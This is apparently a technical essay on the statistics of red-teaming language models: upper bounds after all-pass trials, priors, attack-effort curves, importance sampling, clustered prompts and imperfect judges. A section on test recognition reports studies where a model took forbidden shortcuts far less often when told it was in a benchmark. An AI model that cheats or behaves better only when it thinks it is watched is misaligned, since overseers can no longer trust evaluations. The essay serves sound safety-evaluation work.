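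Suppose an update tripled the expected failure rate from 2% to 6%, and the red team kept the prior's total weight at 50 trials. The prior becomes Beta(3, 47), and after 20 passes the posterior mean is 4.3% instead of 1.4%. The chance of 20 passes is 71% under the old prior and 35% under the new one. The passes are only about twice as probable if the update did no damage, so they are weak evidence for a developer who wants to assume δ = 1.

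Another precaution is to mix the informative prior with a vague one. Suppose the red team gives Beta(1, 49) a weight of 80% and a uniform prior 20%. If 5 of the 20 trials fail, the weight on the informative prior drops to 8%, and the results from earlier versions have little influence. If all 20 pass, it rises to 98%. The mixture protects against an overly optimistic prior when enough trials fail, but it gives little protection when every trial passes, because that result fits almost any optimistic prior.

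*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) studied a related problem, using language models to supply the prior means for small regressions. These priors helped on six of 18 external problems and hurt on four. When a prior was badly centred, estimating its strength from the data reduced the harm to a quarter of that from a fixed, fairly weak prior. This works only if there is enough data to show that the prior is wrong. Twenty passes can show that a prior is much too pessimistic, but they can't correct one that puts the failure rate at 0.1% when it is really 1%.

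### Failure curves over attack effort

A red team can also use results from stronger attacks on the same model. One way is to fit the earthquake engineers' probit curve with attack effort, such as the number of messages an attacker may send, in place of shaking intensity.

Suppose all 20 trials pass with one message, 4 of 20 fail with 10 messages, and 14 of 20 fail with 100. Passes and failures now overlap across message counts, and a curve can predict the failure rate at one message. The table compares three curves, each drawn through the observed rates of 20% and 70%. For the complementary log-log curve, log(−log(1 − p)) is a straight line in the log of the number of messages, where p is the failure rate.

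| Curve | Predicted failure rate with one message | Chance of 20 passes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probit | 1.4% | 76% |
| Logit | 2.6% | 59% |
| Complementary log-log | 4.1% | 44% |

All three predictions are well below the exact upper bound of 13.9%, so the stronger attacks seem to add information. But the predictions differ by a factor of three, and the 20 passes are compatible with all of them. Sampling error in the two observed rates adds further uncertainty.

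A probit curve is useful only if effort is measured on a meaningful scale. Engineers assume that earthquakes of the same intensity are equally dangerous to equipment, but Van Biesbroeck and colleagues point out that this is often untrue because the shaking can differ in frequency. Similarly, ten messages from a skilled attacker are a stronger attack than ten from a beginner, so a red team should keep the attacker and method fixed while it varies the number of messages.

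A probit curve also requires the failure rate to rise with effort and eventually approach 100%. When the engineers measured intensity by peak ground acceleration, failure rates levelled off between 50% and 80% at the strongest shaking they observed. A model could show the same pattern if some requests worked after enough messages and others never did. The probit curve would then be wrong at high effort, and fitting it there could distort its predictions at low effort.

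Finally, the red team needs at least three levels of effort that each produce both passes and failures. Two such levels are enough to estimate the curve's two parameters, but they leave no data for checking its shape.

If effort means the number of independent attempts, m, and every attempt has the same failure rate p, the curve is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, the chance of at least one failure. The curve is different if the rate varies between scenarios, because repeated attempts soon cause a failure in the weak scenarios but take longer in the rest. The table compares a constant rate of 2% with rates drawn from Beta(1, 49), which also average 2%.

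| Attempts | Constant rate | Rates vary between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 67% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

OpenAI reported an 8.5% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, which would mean a failure rate of about 0.6% per attempt if all scenarios were equally vulnerable. If some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, the average rate per attempt must be higher.

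No such formula applies to messages within a conversation, because each message depends on the previous replies. The engineers' evidence for the probit curve comes from pipes and simulations, so it does not show that the curve fits attacks on language models. Before using the curve to estimate the failure rate at a level of effort where every trial passed, a red team should test it by fitting it to some levels and predicting the rate at another.

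### Token probabilities

A pass/fail result leaves out much of what happened in a trial. The biology study also recorded the furthest step each participant completed, which separates a near success from an early mistake. Trials of language models can provide more detail, because a model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

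Nazeri and colleagues use these products to put a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. If H is any set of distinct harmful replies that the testers have found, then

p ≥ sum of P(y) over all replies y in H.

Suppose testers find two such replies, with probabilities of 0.03% and 0.01%. The failure rate for that prompt is then at least 0.04%, or 400 failures per million uses. This bound is certain if the harm classifier is correct, because the testers calculate the probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample. From 20 passes alone, the exact method gives a lower bound of zero.

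Nazeri and colleagues treat a reply as harmful from the moment it contains harmful content, whatever comes next, so the testers don't need to follow every harmful reply to its end. The probability of a harmful opening already includes all its possible continuations, and adding their probabilities separately would count them twice. The method produced bounds above zero for current models.

Similarly, 1 minus the total probability of the harmless replies found is an upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is rarely useful for long replies. A model can phrase a refusal in very many ways, each with a tiny probability, so the total for the replies found may be close to 0, leaving the bound close to 1.

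### Reweighted sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate itself. Testers draw replies from a second model that fails more often than the model under test, and then correct for the difference. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use the standard estimator

p̂ = (1/N) × sum of f(yᵢ) P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ),

where f(yᵢ) is 1 if reply i is a failure and 0 otherwise. P and Q are the reply's probabilities under the tested model and the second model. A failure that the second model produces a thousand times too often counts for one thousandth. The estimate is unbiased as long as the second model can produce every failure that the tested model can.

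Its variance is

(p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the second model's failure rate. D measures how unevenly the second model raises the probabilities of different failures, and it is zero if it raises them all by the same factor.

Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million. Ordinary sampling needs about 100 million replies for a standard error of 10% of the true rate. If the second model fails half the time and D is zero, 100 replies are enough. If D is 10, the number rises to 2,100.

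Real gains are smaller because building a good second model takes computing time and D is never zero. Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 rare events, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method averaged over 800 times the efficiency of ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. They also cite earlier work by Angell and colleagues that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful replies with a probability of about one in 10,000.

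The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples each from the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That would be poor accuracy for a common event, but ordinary sampling with 128 replies would almost certainly put the rate of such rare events at zero. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the family with the 800-fold gain concerned which tokens appeared in the text, which is much easier to check than whether an agent has sabotaged a project.

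Uneven coverage can make the estimates misleading. If the second model almost never fails in one particular way, most samples will miss that kind of failure, so the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will show that a failure type is missing. If none of the sampled replies is a failure, both the estimate and its estimated standard error are zero.

Both methods require the tested model's token probabilities, which an outside tester may not have. They also apply to one prompt at a time, so to estimate a failure rate over many prompts, the red team has to repeat the calculation for a sample of them and average the results. With 20 prompts, the team would have 20 estimated probabilities instead of 20 passes, and could see whether the risk was similar across prompts or came mostly from one.

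## Repeated prompts, chosen prompts and judge errors

The 13.9% upper bound after 20 passes depends on the assumptions that the trials are independent, the prompts come from the setting of interest, and the scoring is correct. An all-pass sample looks the same whether or not these assumptions hold, and no choice of prior corrects the bound if one of them is false.

### Four prompts, five replies each

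Suppose the red team wrote only four prompts and collected five replies to each. The replies will differ because a language model's output is partly random, but a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike replies to the same prompt are in whether they pass or fail. It is 0 when they are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 when each prompt either always fails or always passes.

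A common shortcut is to convert the 20 replies into an effective sample size,

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of replies per prompt. With five replies per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the 20 replies are worth about nine independent ones. Kaur wants red teams to publish this figure but warns against putting it into the exact formula for the upper bound, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

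The beta-binomial model from the previous section handles the repeats directly, with a separate failure rate for each prompt and a mean of p. With c = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that one prompt passes all five times is the product of

((1 − p)c + j)/(c + j) for j = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The upper bound is the value of p at which the fourth power of this product equals 5%.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective size | Beta-binomial bound |
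|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 18.9% | 16.7% |
| 0.3 | 9.1 | 28.1% | 22.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 36.2% | 29.5% |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 52.7% | 52.7% |

The 52.7% bound holds however strongly the repeated runs of a prompt are correlated. The probability that a prompt passes all five runs can't exceed the probability that it passes the first, so in the worst case the 20 trials count as only four, which gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 52.7%.

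Large benchmarks have the same problem, because their writers often produce many prompts from one template. If the 520 prompts of AdvBench came in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, a run with no failures would give a beta-binomial upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.2%, about twice the 0.57% for independent prompts.

The easiest remedy is to use 20 different prompts once each. If the team draws them independently from the population it cares about, the 13.9% bound holds even if some prompts are far more likely than others to cause a failure.

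### An all-pass sample hides the correlation

Failures concentrated on a few prompts would be evidence that trials of the same prompt are correlated, just as failures concentrated in a few versions of a model were. An all-pass sample has no failures, so it can't provide this evidence.

The likelihood doesn't help estimate the correlation either. It is highest at a failure rate of zero, where the correlation makes no difference. At any failure rate above zero, 20 passes become more probable as the correlation rises. If the failure rate is 20%, the probability of 20 passes is 1.2% when the replies are independent and 41% when each prompt's replies either all pass or all fail. An all-pass sample therefore can't rule out the worst row of the table.

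Clustered standard errors, which many analysts use for data like these, are no better. The formula that Bowyer and colleagues examine starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds

(1/n²) × sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

over all pairs of different replies to the same prompt, where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and ȳ is the average. If every reply passes, every y equals ȳ and the extra term is zero. So is the ordinary standard error, and the interval is still a single point.

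Bowyer and colleagues also simulated benchmarks with clustered questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate had the stated coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on clustered standard errors did not have it in small tests, and neither did the Wilson and exact intervals, which assume that questions are independent.

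For four prompts with five clean replies each, that Bayesian model gives an upper bound of about 34%, compared with 13.3% from a uniform prior that ignores the clustering. Much of the difference comes from the model's prior for the correlation, which averages about 0.6. The simulations drew the amount of clustering from this prior, even in the checks that fixed the overall success rate, so they don't show what happens when the prior is wrong. This is a serious gap for all-pass samples, which contain almost no information to correct a wrong prior.

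Published results don't always state which unit the testers counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card gives only the number of prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts that drew a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Nobody outside the company can calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

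### Assuming the worst prior

An assessor who can't defend a full prior can use conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the assessment of safety-critical software. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

Suppose the red team is 75% confident, before any trials, that the failure rate is at most 1%, and it wants to know how confident to be that the rate is at most 5%. The worst prior puts 75% of its weight on a rate of exactly 1%, because a clean run is less probable there than at any lower rate. It puts the other 25% just above 5%, where a clean run is as probable as it can be without the claim being true. After n passes, the confidence is

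0.75 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.95ⁿ).

This probability is 87% after 20 passes and reaches 95% after 45. The exact method needs 59 passes for an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, so the 75% belief saves 14 trials, but the team has to be able to justify that belief.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, account for doubts about whether trials are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate x and the probability λ that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is 1, every trial repeats the result of the first, so the probability of a run of any length without failures is 1 − x.

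Suppose the red team also thinks there is a 5% chance that its results are positively correlated. Under the worst prior, this becomes a 5% chance that the failure rate is just above 5% and every result repeats the first. The next table shows how confidence in the 5% limit changes. In the last column, the team is 75% confident that the failure rate is exactly zero, rather than at most 1%.

| Passes | No doubt about independence | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, rate may be zero |
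|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 84% | 86% |
| 50 | 96% | 88% | 92% |
| 100 | 99% | 85% | 94% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 68% | 94% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 9% | 94% |

With a 5% doubt about the test, confidence peaks after about 55 passes and then falls, because a longer clean run looks more like the result of a faulty test. A model with a 1% failure rate has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500 independent trials, while a test that repeats its first result has a 95% chance of producing 500 passes.

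Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with three ordinary Beta priors, which allow failure rates arbitrarily close to zero. So the effect doesn't depend on assuming that a good model fails exactly 1% of the time, which leaves out much better models that could easily pass 500 trials. Salako and Zhao also proved that, with these priors, confidence always tends to zero if the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation. Confidence doesn't collapse if the assessor also gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but it is hard to defend for a language model.

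Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) consider 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 0.0047%. If the assessor gives even a probability of less than 0.5% to the tests being positively correlated, the bound rises to 10%.

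### How a failure can raise confidence

Salako and Zhao also found that a system with a few failures can eventually justify more confidence than one with none. Their example is a fleet of self-driving cars that has to match the human rate of about one fatal event per 100 million miles. If the fleet never has a fatal event, doubts about independence eventually eliminate confidence that it meets this target. If it has a few and then goes a very long distance without another, confidence can approach 100%.

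This happens because a process that always repeats its first result can't produce both passes and failures. Once the record rules out that process, a long run of passes is again evidence of a low failure rate. Regaining confidence takes far more tests than a record without failures would need if the trials were independent, and each extra failure increases the number. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor began with too strong a suspicion of positive correlation, the worst-case confidence is zero however many passes follow.

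This is not a reason for a red team to hope for a failure. Salako and Zhao name two ways in which an unreliable system could produce a long clean run: the tests may be unusually easy, or the program that checks the results may miss failures. A red team can test for both directly, which running more trials of the same kind would not do. It can insert transcripts of known failures to see whether the scoring detects them, and it can try its prompts on a model it knows is unsafe.

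### Test prompts and real use

Red teams choose prompts that they expect to cause failures, so the failure rates they measure depend on the attacker, the scoring rule and the sampling as well as the model. A red-team test with no failures gives a cautious estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use only if the red team's prompts are harder than whatever causes failures in use. People often assume that they are, because they expect ordinary users to be less likely to provoke a failure.

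Suppose 1% of real requests resemble the red team's prompts. Twenty passes on those prompts limit the failure rate for that 1% to 13.9%, so these requests add at most 0.14 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The passes put no limit on the failure rate for the other 99% of requests. An agent might resist every attempt to extract a password and still delete a customer's files by mistake during routine work.

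Kaur compared the text of two attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard similarity score, the benchmark prompts averaged about 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks.

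### When a failed attack is evidence

A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attack would have succeeded more often against an unsafe model. Let q₁ be the probability that an attack succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur defines the discrimination of one trial as

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|,

which is the number of bits of evidence that a pass provides. Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Independent trials add up, so 20 passes provide 20κ bits.

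| Success on unsafe model | Success on acceptable model | Bits from 20 passes | Odds of an unsafe model fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 10 | About 1,000 |
| 30% | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.15 | 1.1 |

The attack is equally good at breaking unsafe models in the first three rows, yet the evidence ranges from overwhelming to none.

If the attack works in ten of ten independent attempts on a model known to be unsafe, the exact lower bound on q₁ is 74.1%. Estimating q₀ is harder, because the team needs a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. When there is no good estimate of q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which can only understate the evidence.

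The exact bound of 13.9% doesn't depend on either probability. If the attacks are weak, it is still a valid limit on how often such attacks succeed. How well the attacks distinguish safe models from unsafe ones matters when someone uses the result to argue that the model is safe.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In a cheating test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

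A model with a 7% failure rate passes 20 independent trials 23% of the time, while one with a 34% rate does so in about one of every 4,000 sets of 20. A red team whose setup reveals that it is a test could therefore see no failures in 20 trials from a model that cheats in a third of its other runs. The work, which peralice calls tentative, covers one environment and one change to the prompt, picked as the most telling of the changes in an earlier post.

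Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An agent could therefore fail a test because it has misunderstood what its testers want.

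Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that 24 of 37 open-weight models could detect tests better than chance, though none did so very reliably. Changing how a prompt framed the situation had a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons on HarmBench and raised compliance by as much as 30 percentage points. They conclude that good behaviour in tests overstates safety in use. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that this isn't true of every test.

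Analysts also cannot correct a failure rate with a single measure of how often the model notices the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes at least two kinds of awareness with opposite effects on behaviour, so the total could stay the same while the risk changed. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

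Trials can also stop being independent when a model recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises the red team's setup and refuses everything from then on, its 20 passes all have the same cause and provide little more evidence than one. The best available check is to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but only the company that holds the data can do this, and only after release.

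### Missed failures and false alarms

So far a failure has meant a trial that really was a failure. In practice, testers often use another language model as the judge, and judges make mistakes. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of real passes that it marks as failures. The observed failure rate, r, is then

r = ps + (1 − p)f, which gives p = (r − f)/(s − f).

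The formula for p requires s to be larger than f, which means the judge must mark real failures as failures more often than it marks real passes as failures.

After 20 passes, the exact bound of 13.9% applies to r, the rate at which the judge marks trials as failures. If the judge has no false alarms and catches 70% of failures, the bound on the true failure rate is 0.139/0.7, or 19.9%.

| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 20 passes |
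|---|---|
| 100% | 13.9% |
| 90% | 15.5% |
| 70% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 27.8% |
| 13.9% or less | No useful bound |

Assuming no false alarms is the cautious choice here because it gives a higher upper bound on the failure rate. At any given failure rate, a judge that sometimes raises false alarms is less likely to flag none of the 20 trials. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and the same 70% sensitivity, the bound would be 17.5%.

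For an all-fail sample, false alarms matter more. If the judge reports 20 failures in 20 trials, the lower bound on r is 86.1%. With perfect sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 30%, the lower bound on the true failure rate falls to 80.1%.

People can usually check for false alarms quickly by reading the trials the judge marked as failures. Missed failures are hidden among the passes, and if real failures are rare, someone may have to read hundreds of transcripts to find one.

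The table also treats the judge's sensitivity as known. Suppose the red team tested its judge on 20 transcripts of known failures and the judge caught 14. The estimated sensitivity is 70%, but its 97.5% lower bound is 45.7%. The 97.5% upper bound on r after 20 passes is 16.8%. Dividing that by 45.7% gives an upper bound of 36.8% on the failure rate, with at least 95% confidence overall. If the judge had caught 30 out of 30 known failures, the bound would be 19.0%.

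All of this assumes that the judge misses failures in the new model at the same rate as in the transcripts, but a new model may fail in subtler ways. The judge's mistakes may also be correlated, since a judge that misses one coded password will probably miss the next. If the 20 trials were five replies to each of four prompts, the safe bound on r would be 52.7%, and a known sensitivity of 70% would raise the bound on the true rate to 75.3%.

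### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Arawjo recommends a more general correction called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the trials, and the analyst corrects the judge's overall average by the average difference between their labels and the judge's verdicts. The evalstats package applies this correction to confidence intervals and nine common hypothesis tests.

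Arawjo's simulations give good reason not to rely on high agreement between judges and people. Cohen's κ (unrelated to Kaur's κ) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and researchers often call values above 0.8 "almost perfect". In one simulated case with pass/fail scores, a test using a judge with a κ of 0.81 gave false positives about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The corrected tests stayed close to 5%, provided people labelled a random sample.

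Arawjo suggests 30 or more human labels per model or condition, and no fewer than 15. The judge is useful if the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is at least 0.4. At that level, the human labels are as informative as about one and a half times as many would be without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing. The labelled trials have to be separate from any that the developer used to improve the judge, or the correction will underestimate the judge's errors.

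This correction fails on an all-pass sample. If the judge passes every trial and people agree about every trial they label, the differences between their labels average zero and don't vary, so the correction treats the judge as perfect. The squared correlation is undefined, because neither set of labels varies. Arawjo acknowledges the danger of 100% agreement and says evalstats doesn't yet guard against it.

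As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition's labelled set, one a false alarm and the other a missed failure. These give the correction some disagreement to use while leaving the estimated bias at zero. This is a sensible precaution, but, like the half a failure and half a pass that Firth's penalty adds, it makes the interval's width depend partly on data that nobody observed.

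Suppose a judge passes 1,000 trials, and people check 30 of them at random and find no failures. The 30 human labels alone give an exact upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. With no evidence about the judge's sensitivity, the other 970 verdicts can't lower that bound, because a judge that never reports a failure would have produced the same 1,000 passes. The red team would learn more about the judge from 30 labelled failures from other models than from 30 more labelled passes.
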